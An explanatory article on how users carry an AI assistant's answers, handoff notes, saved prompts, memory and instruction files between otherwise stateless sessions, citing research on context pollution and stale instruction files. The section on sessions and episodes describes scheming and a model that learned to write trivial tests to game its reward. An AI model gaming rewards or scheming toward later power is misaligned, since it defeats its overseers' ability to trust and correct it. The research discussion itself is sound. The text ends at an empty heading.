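# Users as a memory channel between an AI assistant's sessions

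## What a stateless assistant forgets and what its users bring back

A session is one conversation with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, from an empty chat to its close. A stateless assistant carries nothing from one session into the next unless someone supplies it again as input. But users save answers, reuse prompts and act on advice, so some of what the assistant wrote in one session reaches a later one. The user channel is this path between sessions through the user.

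In a hypothetical but ordinary week, a tenant with a damp patch on her kitchen wall uses an assistant whose memory she has switched off. On Monday she describes the patch, and the assistant attributes it to condensation and suggests a dehumidifier. On Tuesday she opens a new chat, pastes in Monday's answer and asks for a letter to her landlord based on it. In the same chat she asks for a reusable prompt for questions about the flat. The assistant writes three sentences of instructions to act as a building surveyor and ask about ventilation first, and she saves them in her notes app. On Wednesday she starts a new chat with those sentences and asks about the bathroom. On Friday she pastes nothing and asks which dehumidifier suits a kitchen of twelve square metres.

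On Monday, a user asks an assistant about a damp wall, and it tells her the cause is condensation. On Friday, she asks for help choosing a dehumidifier in a new chat that contains no trace of Monday's. She is shopping for one only because of Monday's answer, and would be looking for a plumber if the assistant had told her a pipe was leaking. If the diagnosis was wrong, the assistant will have trouble catching the mistake on Friday because her question doesn't mention the wall.

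### Why nothing survives on its own

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text in small pieces called tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The model's output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Ordinary use doesn't change these weights, so the model that answers on Friday is the same one that answered on Monday unless the company has replaced it with a new version.

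Conversations can also change a model's weights, more slowly, through training. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. Training pools many people's chats and doesn't rely on what the tenant types on Friday, so it is not part of the user channel.

Apart from its weights, the model can draw only on its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to a working memory. Anthropic's current models have a window of one million tokens, about 750,000 English words, and its other models have 200,000 tokens. A 400-word answer fills about 0.05% of the larger window, so space hardly limits what users can bring back, although Anthropic warns that accuracy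 and recall fall as the window fills.

Even within a session, the model retains nothing from one message to the next. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Using the Messages API*, explains that the interface is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history with every request. When the tenant asks her third question on Monday, the model receives her first two questions and its answers along with the new question. OpenAI likewise describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Both companies will store the transcript if a developer prefers. Anthropic has a trial feature whose threads expire five minutes after the last request, while OpenAI offers conversation objects that developers can keep using across sessions and devices. These features change who keeps the transcript, but the model still works from text supplied to it. When developers chain responses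 by reference instead of resending them, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

On Tuesday, the tenant did by hand what the chat application does automatically within a session, but less faithfully, because she chose what to paste and could have changed it. Anthropic tells developers that they can write the earlier "assistant" messages in a request themselves instead of using Claude's. Pasted text is no easier to verify. If she had cut the caveats from Monday's answer, nothing in Tuesday's session would have shown it.

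Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue from this that systems built on language models are not agents in the normal sense. They say any persistence these systems appear to have depends on how a user curates, summarises or appends earlier outputs, and is not a property of the model. One can doubt the claim about agency and still accept that, with memory off, the user decides what comes back and in what state.

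### Memory as a product

Companies have worked around statelessness with explicit memory, a product feature that stores facts or summaries from past sessions and inserts them into new ones. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to cover all of a user's past chats, without changing the model's weights. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and placed it in the context of every new chat.

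Willison noticed the effect when he asked ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT gave his earlier mentions of the town as one reason. A model's account of its own output is weak evidence, but the summary Willison then extracted did list the town, along with his fondness for pelicans.

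By late 2026, memory had become the usual setting, and users who wanted a stateless assistant generally had to choose one. Claude saves memory as a set of topics while the user chats, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists it as on by default for individual plans, including free ones. According to Syracuse University's guide for its own users, Claude's memory became available to all users in March 2026. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Google also turned on learning from past chats by default when it brought the feature to Gemini, as it announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

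The usual way to ask is a temporary chat, and the label covers different things. In May 2026, when Axios reported on the change in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, ChatGPT's temporary chats neither used nor updated memory. That changed in late August, as Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT*, a news item on the release notes. The user now picks one of two settings before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*:

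- An "Unpersonalized" chat uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins.
- A "Personalized" chat can use all three.

Neither kind of temporary chat adds to memory while it stays temporary, but if the user later saves the chat, it may add to memory like any other. Even the strictest setting is only almost stateless, because OpenAI reserves the right to use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

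Claude's equivalent, the incognito chat, neither uses memory nor adds to it, and the user cannot convert it into a regular chat later. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* confirms that the user's saved styles and personal preferences still apply. If the tenant had put her three surveyor sentences into those preferences, they would shape every incognito chat she opened, even with explicit memory off. ChatGPT's unpersonalized chats would exclude the same sentences if she had saved them as custom instructions, the text in a user's settings that is normally added before each new conversation.

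Saved settings, such as custom instructions, blur the line between explicit memory and the user channel, because the product stores the text and inserts it each time. The distinction depends on who chose the words. Software picks what to keep in explicit memory, while a person chooses what goes into custom instructions. If that person copied the words from an earlier session, they have travelled through the user channel. Import tools are harder to classify. In *Make the switch*, Maryam Sanglaji of Google describes how Gemini accepts memories and chat history from other AI apps. The user carries one assistant's text to another, but only once and in bulk, and Gemini's own memory then takes over.

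### From one session's output to another's input

The user channel has three steps. The assistant writes something, the user stores it, and the user supplies it again. The user might store it in a notes app, on a settings page or in their head. Some material is lost at every step because people ignore much of what they read, lose some of what they save and shorten what they paste. Nobody has to intend any of this. The tenant was not trying to give the assistant a memory, and on Friday she may not have been thinking of Monday.

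Users bring material back in one of two forms. The first, carried text, is wording from an earlier session that the user saves and supplies again, whole or edited, like Monday's answer on Tuesday and the surveyor prompt on Wednesday. Anyone with both transcripts can compare them and find the shared passage. Carried text also puts the model's own earlier output back into its context. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 2026) found that within single conversations, models rely too heavily on their earlier answers and repeat the errors in them.

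Carried influence is a belief, habit or wish that an earlier session left in the user and that changes what they ask next. Friday's dehumidifier question is an example. Comparing transcripts would not reveal the influence, and neither would checking whether the question makes sense alone, because it does. Huang and colleagues classed 36.4% of user turns within longer conversations as self-contained, meaning that a model could answer them without seeing anything earlier. This does not show whether the users would have asked the same things without the earlier answers.

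### Sessions and episodes

The channel also matters for how companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning, a training process scores a model's outputs with a number called the reward and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This training is divided into episodes, and in the textbook picture, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, one episode has no effect on the environment of the next. This holds for chess, since the pieces go back to their starting squares after each game. But an assistant's environment is largely its user, so one session can change the environment of the next, as when the tenant returns on Friday having already taken Monday's advice.

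The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), separates two meanings of "episode". An episode in the intuitive sense is whatever natural unit the designers give a reward for, such as one chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of what it does. The two can differ. If designers call each session an episode but the reward responds to what the same person does a week later, the incentivized episode is at least a week long. From here on, "episode" means the incentivized episode.

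Myopic training rewards a model only for results within the current episode. The idea is fairly old by the standards of the field. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described agents that maximise reward in the present step alone and so have no incentive to carry out long-term plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the mathematics, again for single steps. Treat each of the tenant's sessions as one step and write R₁ for the reward from Monday's, R₂ for Tuesday's and so on. Ordinary training over the whole week would favour Monday outputs that raise

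R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero and leaves only R₁. An output that makes Friday's session easier to score well on then earns nothing extra on Monday.

Some designers want episodes closed in this way because a model that gains nothing from later sessions has less reason to plan for them. An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows the problem on a small scale. A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. It learned to write trivial tests when training counted the reward from both steps, but not when training was myopic. Carlsmith is concerned with a larger problem he calls scheming, in which a model performs well in training as a means to gaining power afterwards. He lists goals that extend past the end of the episode among the prerequisites for scheming.

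Rewarding a model only for what happens within an episode removes a training pressure toward longer-term goals, but the model could still develop them. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded for collecting coins within ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting coins for all time, because both goals score the same during those ten minutes. Users give one session's output a way to affect a later session. Whether training ever rewards a model for using this channel depends on how the company collects its data and assigns the reward.

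### Three reasons two sessions look alike

Suppose that on Friday the tenant had instead asked about mould in the bathroom and got an answer much like Monday's. The similarity could have three explanations. The first is the weights, since the same model tends to treat similar questions similarly and would have given a stranger with a mouldy bathroom much the same advice. The second is the tenant herself, who has the same flat, budget and way of phrasing things, and would have brought them to a human surveyor too. The third is carry-over, in which Monday's output changed what she typed on Friday. Only carry-over is continuity as meant here, the degree to which later sessions would have gone differently had an earlier output been different. Changing Monday's answer while holding everything else fixed would not remove similarity that came from the weights or her circumstances.

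Nobody can settle the question by reading two transcripts. Perrier and Bennett point out that the same query can produce different outputs each time, so sessions can diverge by chance. A company may also replace the model between sessions, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's default in May 2026.

Explicit memory made it hard for Willison to tell what caused a result. He gave ChatGPT an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out the location, then realised that his earlier chats had already revealed the town. A correct guess might have come from skill at reading photographs or from the stored summary, so he had to run the experiment again from scratch. The tenant cannot start again in the same way, because she will still believe that the wall has condensation when she opens an empty chat. To find out what difference Monday's answer made, someone would need to compare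 her with other people with damp walls who got a different answer.

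## Pasting earlier answers and summaries into a new session

The simplest way to carry text between sessions is to copy an answer and paste it into a new chat. Suppose a tenant tells the assistant on Monday that a damp patch on her wall spreads after heavy rain. The answer opens with two paragraphs on condensation and recommends a dehumidifier. Further down, it says that a leaking gutter could cause a similar patch and advises against repainting until the wall has dried. On Tuesday she wants a short letter to her landlord, so she pastes only the first two paragraphs into a new chat, which leaves out the gutter and the advice about repainting.

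She copied only from the answer, so the pasted text leaves out the rain, which she had mentioned in her question. It also leaves out the gutter, the assistant's one expression of doubt. The assistant had rejected the option of asking the landlord to repaint, but she didn't copy that part either, so it may well suggest repainting in the new chat. The letter will probably name condensation as the cause more firmly than Monday's answer did.

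People differ in how carefully they select what to paste. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 participants used those answers, including each copy and paste. Participants who let more errors into their finished work tended to copy entire sections at once and edit little, while those who caught more errors often edited the text after pasting it. The participants were pasting into a task page, not a new chat, so this is only indirect evidence about text carried between sessions. If the tenant copies everything, she brings back the caveats along with the errors.

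The chat application then sends the two paragraphs and the request for a letter as a single message from the user. If the tenant had continued in Monday's chat, the same paragraphs would have reached the model as its own earlier words. In the new chat, nothing distinguishes them from her own writing. Even if she adds "this is what you told me yesterday", the model can't rule out that she wrote the diagnosis herself or copied it from a surveyor's report or another company's assistant.

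Starting a new chat does give her some control that she lacks in the old one. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) points out that Gemini lets users edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit any earlier message but open a separate branch of the conversation for each edit. Neither kind of edit removes a mistake from the turns before it. Copying only the good part of an answer into an empty chat does leave the mistake out, provided the user can tell which part is good.

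### Handoff notes

A handoff note is a summary that the assistant writes at the end of one session for the user to paste into the next. People ask for one when a chat has grown too long or gone wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT needs a one-click project handoff system when conversations reach context limits*, a subscriber describes hitting the length limit mid-project and having to ask the old chat for a summary, prepare documents and explain the project to the new chat. A reply suggests keeping files and saved summaries in ChatGPT's projects feature but gives no timeline for an automatic handoff.

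Huang and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a user had GPT-4 write a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. The population was supposed to stay at ten candidates. When the user reported that it did not, the model's first fix left two, its second left eight, and its third left two again. The user then asked for a text, including the code, to paste into a new conversation so that ChatGPT could "continue where we left off".

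A handoff note differs from a pasted answer mainly in who selects the content. The tenant picked two paragraphs from an answer the assistant had written for her. With a handoff note, the model chooses what to include and writes new text for a reader who has seen none of the conversation. A good note can therefore include what a pasted answer tends to lose. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming tool, recommends listing finished work along with the evidence for it, and warns that a new session may otherwise propose an approach the user has already rejected. The sample note in *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) has separate entries for the evidence observed, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action.

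But the user gives up some control. When she pastes an answer, she has seen the paragraphs she leaves out, but to find what a handoff note omits, she would have to reread the whole chat. Like any other pasted text, the note also reaches the next session as a message from her. If it ends with "next, ask the landlord for a dehumidifier", the assistant's suggestion now appears as her instruction.

Most of the evidence on what these notes lose comes from AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, handing work to one another with no person in between. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracked a fixed restriction as one agent passed work to the next. The restriction survived in all 120 cases when the next agent received it directly, but in only 65.8% when the handoff put a deadline ahead of it. The share was the same when the handoff left an unresolved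 approval for someone later in the chain. KC and Budathoki interrupted agents halfway through programming tasks. According to Yibo Liu, whose own experiment comes next, they found that notes saved the second agent work but did less to improve its chances of solving the task.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tried to separate what a writer fails to say from what it never worked out. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each game's complete rules fit into 300 characters, and a model given those rules reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts, compared with 0.6% without them. The length of a 300-character note therefore does not explain its failure in one of these games.

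Liu then compared two ways of learning a game over eight attempts. In one, a single agent played all eight and kept its full history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each received only a 300-character note from the agent before. All six models did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what they gained from having the full history. After eight attempts, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

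In another version, each agent still received only 300 characters, but the note's writer could first read the record of every earlier attempt. On the games where the chain had lost most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. So summarising summaries did much more damage than keeping the note short. Asking the writers to record their evidence, or keep a structured list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

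A user who asks for a note at the end of every chat is running Liu's chain by hand. By the third chat, the assistant sees only the second note and the current conversation, and the first note may already have left out the tenant's remark about the rain. She would do better to keep the transcripts and have the assistant write each note from all of them. Another user in the OpenAI thread describes replacing one-off notes with a shared document that the assistant helps to update during the work. This avoids having to record everything at the end, but the document could lose information in the same way if it holds only conclusions. Longer notes helped in Liu's games because they carried raw observations forward.

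In the genetic algorithm case, according to Huang and colleagues, the model kept rearranging the same two variables and never examined the function that produced new candidates in pairs, which was the source of the trouble. Even a faithful summary of that conversation would have given the next session the broken code and a wrong explanation of why it was broken.

### Context pollution

Context pollution happens when a model rereads its earlier answers and carries their errors or habits of style into later ones. Barry and Hines use the term more broadly, to include instructions the user has since changed her mind about. Huang and colleagues measured the narrower kind, using 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM.

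They had four models answer the later messages in these conversations afresh. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the others were three smaller open models: Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered with five different amounts of history:

- the full conversation
- the user's earlier messages, with a placeholder where each answer had been
- only the most recent exchange
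- the user's earlier messages, with a one-sentence summary of each answer
- nothing except the current message

Another model, GPT-5, judged each answer against the one written with the full conversation. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

The one-sentence summaries matched or beat the full history on quality for three of the four models and on staying on topic for all four, with roughly an eighth of the context. Keeping only the most recent exchange did about as well. Giving the model no earlier context was clearly worse in every case, so people have good reason to paste something. Some messages don't need a pasted answer or summary, though. Of the later user turns, 36.4% were self-contained, and another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, which models could often act on with only the user's own earlier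 messages.

In one conversation that shows how the pollution works, a user asked for code to plot data with UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and later asked for t-SNE, another method for the same purpose. With the UMAP code still in its context, GPT-5.2 carried over the Jaccard metric, a way of measuring how far apart two data points are. The metric suited UMAP, but Huang and colleagues report that it is incompatible with the t-SNE routine the code used. When they removed the earlier answers and kept the user's messages, GPT-5.2 wrote t-SNE code without the bug.

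They found pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 answers, or 14.3%. The figure depends on the judgement of another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, although the researchers checked some cases themselves. To test whether the length of the history caused the pollution, they took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier answers with irrelevant text of the same length. The pollution disappeared in all 96. In one rerun, GPT-5.2 apologised for the irrelevant text, which it treated as its own earlier replies.

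All of these tests took place within single conversations, so applying their results to text that a user pastes into a new session is an inference. The inference is reasonable for content, since a model can copy faulty code in its context window however the code got there. But in these tests the earlier answers appeared as the model's own, while a pasted answer comes from the user. The model might follow pasted text less closely for that reason, or more closely because the user seems to endorse it.

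The surrounding text also differs. Huang and colleagues always included the question when they showed a model an earlier answer, whereas the tenant pasted only the answer. A handoff note is most like the one-sentence summaries, but the model received those along with everything the user had written, word for word, and a note usually replaces the user's messages too. If the results carry over, the tenant might get a better letter by pasting her own description of the patch with a one-line version of the diagnosis.

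### Where pasted text ends

When a message contains both pasted and typed text, the model also has to tell them apart. Suppose the tenant pastes her draft letter, asks the assistant to polish it, and types underneath that she barely slept last night. She is making conversation, but the assistant could add the remark to the letter.

Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, measured how often models edit a user's remark into the pasted text. They assembled 300 editing requests from public collections of code, prose, scientific writing and technical posts, and put a casual remark on the line below each passage. They counted an error, which they call absorption, when the remark's meaning appeared in the edited text but not in an edit of the same passage without the remark. For instance, when the remark below a technical question was "I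 barely slept last night", DeepSeek V4 Pro added "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified" to the question.

All 20 models absorbed some remarks, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the rate in any model, but putting markers at the start and end of the passage significantly reduced it in 19. The table gives the share of remarks absorbed for the highest and lowest scorers and for three frontier models.

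| Model | Remark on next line | Blank line first | Markers around passage | Markers and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7% | 72.3% | 35.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 11.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% |

The instruction in the last column was to leave out anything beyond the markers. It nearly eliminated the error in these five models, but on one set of 50 programming tasks it also led Claude Opus 4.8 to return 16 programs that were not valid Python, eight of them because the model had copied the markers into the code. With markers alone, all 50 programs were valid.

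Whether a model absorbs a remark also depends on how well the remark fits the text around it. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, absorbed 86% to 98% of casual remarks in short prose edits, but 2% or less in code. When the researchers replaced the casual remark under a piece of code with a programmer's comment, Claude Opus 4.8's absorption rate rose from zero to 81%.

Panthi and colleagues measured how often models mistake a user's typed words for part of the text she pasted. They did not test whether models make the reverse mistake, taking pasted words for the user's own opinion or obeying an instruction inside them, or whether a model can recognise its own earlier writing. We therefore can't use their rates to estimate how often an assistant would mistake Monday's diagnosis for something the tenant believes on other grounds. The rates do show that models are unreliable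 at finding an unmarked boundary between typed and pasted text, like the one in the tenant's Tuesday message.

Some software has begun to mark pasted text. Since September 2026, the chat box of Claude Code in the code editor VS Code has marked pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. Panthi and colleagues calculate that this threshold would miss 100 of their 300 examples. The mark also separates only pasted text from typed text and does not show who wrote the pasted part. If a user combines an old answer with her own comments elsewhere and pastes in the whole message, it would count as one paste.

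### Moving memory between assistants

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a memory import feature that lets users bring what another assistant has written about them into Claude. Willison (2026) reproduced the text behind it on 1 March and remarked that the feature "is a prompt". The user copies this prompt from Claude's settings and pastes it into the assistant she is leaving, which writes out what it has stored or learned about her. She then copies that output and pastes it into a box in Claude, as Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* explains.

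Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the full text of the prompt, which is a request for a very thorough handoff note. The note should cover personal details, projects, preferences and any corrections the user has made, in the user's own words where possible and without summarising. The prompt ends with a request for the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but the user has little other evidence that it is. Engadget suggests first switching ChatGPT to its slower "Thinking" mode to get a more thorough account, so the note's contents may depend on the mode used.

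Claude then filters the account again, extracting what it takes to be the key information and storing it as separate entries. Because Anthropic designed Claude's memory around work, it may drop personal details such as the tenant's damp wall. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in what the user imports. She can remove anything sensitive before pasting and review the entries afterwards, which is more checking than most pasted text gets. Checking also matters more here than with a pasted answer, because an error in memory can affect every later chat that uses it instead of just one.

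Gemini's import tool, which followed later in March, borrowed Anthropic's method of a copied prompt and a pasted summary, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories*. Users can instead upload their complete chat histories, up to five gigabytes. If Liu's finding holds outside his games, uploading the histories is safer, because the new assistant can read the conversations instead of relying on another assistant's summary.

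### How often people paste across sessions

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often users paste earlier answers or summaries into new sessions. Panthi and colleagues came closest when they searched WildChat and a second public collection of chats for opening messages that combine a block of text with a request from the user. Their software found 20,348, and they estimated that at least 16,557 were genuine after checking 100 by hand. They warn against reading this as a rate, because they had screened for such messages. The logs also don't record copying and pasting, so the text could have come from an email or a website instead of an earlier chat.

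Other studies don't show how often people carry text between sessions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded each paste, but in a laboratory and within a single task. Barry and Hines surveyed 17 people, 15 of them technology professionals, about how they use chatbots and when they would start a new conversation. That group is too small and unusual to give a rate. The forum thread and the genetic algorithm conversation show that some people write handoff notes and carry them to new sessions, and Anthropic and Google evidently expect enough people to move their memories to justify building tools for it. Measuring how often this happens would require linking each user's sessions and looking for passages that appear in more than one.

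## Prompt libraries and instructions that the assistant drafts for itself

Standing text is wording that a user saves once and that goes into many later sessions, like the three surveyor sentences in the tenant's notes app. If an assistant wrote it, a wrong guess from one session can affect every later session that includes it, as an error in imported memory can.

Standing text can also carry more weight than an ordinary message. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe how the programming tool Claude Code places a project's instruction file before the user's request. It introduces the file with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls such a file "authoritative by placement". That authority makes the file dangerous once it is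 out of date, and the text doesn't show the model when someone last checked it.

### Saved prompts

The assistant wrote the surveyor prompt, and the tenant can edit it in her notes. The model receives it only when she pastes it in, so she has the text in front of her each time and may notice if it no longer fits.

Prompt libraries make prompts easier to reuse. *Wordflow* (2024), a research design for a prompt library, shows each prompt as a card that the user can edit and share. She can sort the prompts by name, date or how often she has run them. The run count doesn't measure quality, so a prompt with a bad assumption would rise up the list as fast as a good one that she ran equally often.

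If the tenant posts the surveyor prompt that an assistant wrote for her, strangers who use it will also have their chats about damp start with ventilation. A few collections could spread a prompt widely. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) examined 92 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 8.7% of the repositories held over 90% of the prompts. According to *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026), shared collections typically lack numbered releases, enforceable review rules and logs that link an answer to the exact prompt behind it. Someone who copied the tenant's prompt would probably never learn that she had corrected it.

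### Custom instructions drafted by the assistant

Once the user has saved custom instructions, whether she or the assistant wrote them, the product adds them to new chats without her having to paste them. She can edit them, but she may not see them again unless she opens the settings page.

Suppose the tenant wants to stop describing her flat in every chat, so she ends Tuesday's by asking for "instructions based on how we work". The assistant drafts them from that chat alone, and she installs the draft unchanged. A month later she finds its answers too curt and asks for a revision in a new chat. The assistant has the installed instructions and her complaint, but not the conversation that produced the instructions. The text might change as follows.

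| What happened on Tuesday | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted a shorter letter because the landlord's web form had a word limit | Keep answers short. | Be concise but thorough. |
| She couldn't afford a plumber that month | Don't suggest hiring tradespeople. | Prefer practical, low-cost solutions. |
| She pasted in the assistant's diagnosis | The flat has a condensation problem. | The user is dealing with condensation. |
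| She mentioned the kitchen's size and its single-glazed windows | The kitchen is 12 square metres, with single glazing. | (removed) |

Only the last row contains what she wanted to save, and the revision removed it. The other three rules began as guesses about how far something applied or whether it was true. A word limit for one letter became a rule for every answer, and a month without spare money became a lasting preference. The diagnosis is now stated without doubt. If her bedroom ceiling gets wet in November, the instructions will lead the assistant to suspect condensation rather than suggest a roofer.

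The assistant couldn't fix the first rule because the installed text didn't mention the web form. It kept the old rule and added her complaint, which left two conflicting demands. Each further revision makes it harder to tell which words came from her.

Research on automatic rewriting shows a similar loss of detail. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes "context collapse", in which a model told to rewrite all its accumulated guidance at each step compresses it into a much shorter summary, and performance falls sharply. The paper also cites work on writing software tests in which repeated optimisation kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Drift can also be sudden. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), a chain of Mistral-7B models continuing one another's stories began producing strings of hashtags at the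 fourteenth step. Mistral-7B is small and old by current standards, so the example shows only that sudden drift is possible.

The tenant could ask the assistant to check its own draft, but *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites evidence that a model's first output biases its later judgements and that models rate their own writing above comparable text from elsewhere. It recommends reviewing the text in a separate session without telling the model who wrote it. Custom instructions also apply in new chats, so the model would be following the rules while judging them. She would do better to paste the rules into one of ChatGPT's unpersonalized chats, which leave custom instructions out.

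She may also be slow to suspect the instructions. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed.

There is little evidence on what people do with custom instructions. *Offscript* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people use the feature than to how well prompting methods work. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) collected custom instructions that people had posted on Reddit over two years, but a posted instruction doesn't show whether a person or a model drafted it.

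### Instruction files for coding assistants

Programmers leave a better record because they usually keep every version of a project's files. A file usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md contains instructions for a coding agent on how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. Anyone who can change the project can edit this file, and so can the agent with their permission. The agent loads the file at the start of every session, whichever team member is using it.

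In October 2026, Zarzycki (*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects. Of these, 26.3% had at least one of the two files, with a median of 818 words of instructions. Several tools offer an "/init" command that has the agent examine the project and write the file itself. Zarzycki found traces of such a command in 15.8% of instruction sets, and 17.7% were added in a change marked as an agent's work. The true shares may be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

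*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists "Init Fossilization" among the common mistakes, in which a team keeps the generated file as its permanent configuration even after parts of it are no longer relevant. Anthropic advises users to keep updating the file, for instance when they retype a correction from an earlier session. A user who follows this advice turns her reaction to one session into an instruction for all later ones.

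Xu and Wu tested what happens when the file is out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file required one convention and the existing code used another, such as two different ways of reporting messages. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

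Their explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as the output of a file-reading tool. Companies train models to give tool output less authority than instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The researchers then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code when the two disagreed. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. These results don't show whether an installed rule would also override something the user types in the chat, such as the tenant's remark that her ceiling drips after rain.

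Outdated files are fairly common. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) ran a checker for outdated references on the instruction files of 356 repositories, and it flagged 23.0% of them, as Xu and Wu report. But agents don't always follow these files. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which agents followed their instructions less closely as a session went on.

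### Why instructions accumulate

People add rules far more readily than they remove them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions across 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% went in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a rewrite, growth was 2.8% per saved change before the rewrite and 4.8% after it.

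Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding a rule is easy, while removing one safely requires knowing why it is there. If two rules prevent the same fault, removing either one looks harmless, but removing both brings the fault back. A full check would have to try every combination of rules, which for the median file of 39 instructions means 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. Someone who remembers the reason for a rule can check that rule alone.

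Suppose the chance that the reason is still recoverable after *a* changes to the file is e^(−ba), where *b* is the rate of forgetting. A maintainer deletes a rule only if she can recover the reason and finds the rule unnecessary, so the chance of deletion at that age is no higher. Added up over all ages, these chances come to a finite total, which means that some share *S* of the rules is never deleted. If each change adds *A* rules, the file's size after *t* changes is roughly

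A × S × t

and it keeps growing even when the project's needs stay the same. Chakrabarti estimates *b* at 0.222, which means that half the reasons are lost after about three changes, and *S* at 74.5%. If a team adds four rules with each change, about three of them stay for good.

The data from real projects are only correlational, so Chakrabarti also ran an experiment in which models maintained instructions for another model and saw only partial feedback on its work. After 51 rounds, the instructions were 211.3% larger than a reference set when the maintainers wrote no comments, but only 1.4% larger when they could record the reason for each rule in a comment. Both sets of instructions worked equally well. The instructions grew more when the maintainers were more capable. In a 15-round version without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.68 times as many instructions as the reference set,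 and Claude Opus 5 ended with 6.72 times as many.

Here the text grows, while *Agentic Context Engineering* describes text that shrinks, probably because the revisions are made differently. Text tends to grow when each change adds a line and to shrink when a model rewrites everything. Either way, the reasons for the instructions are easily lost, and often nobody wrote them down. Zarzycki found no stated reason for 74.0% of the directives in project files. The tenant could have preserved her reason by having the assistant write "keep letters to the landlord short, because his web form has a word limit".

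### What company system prompts look like

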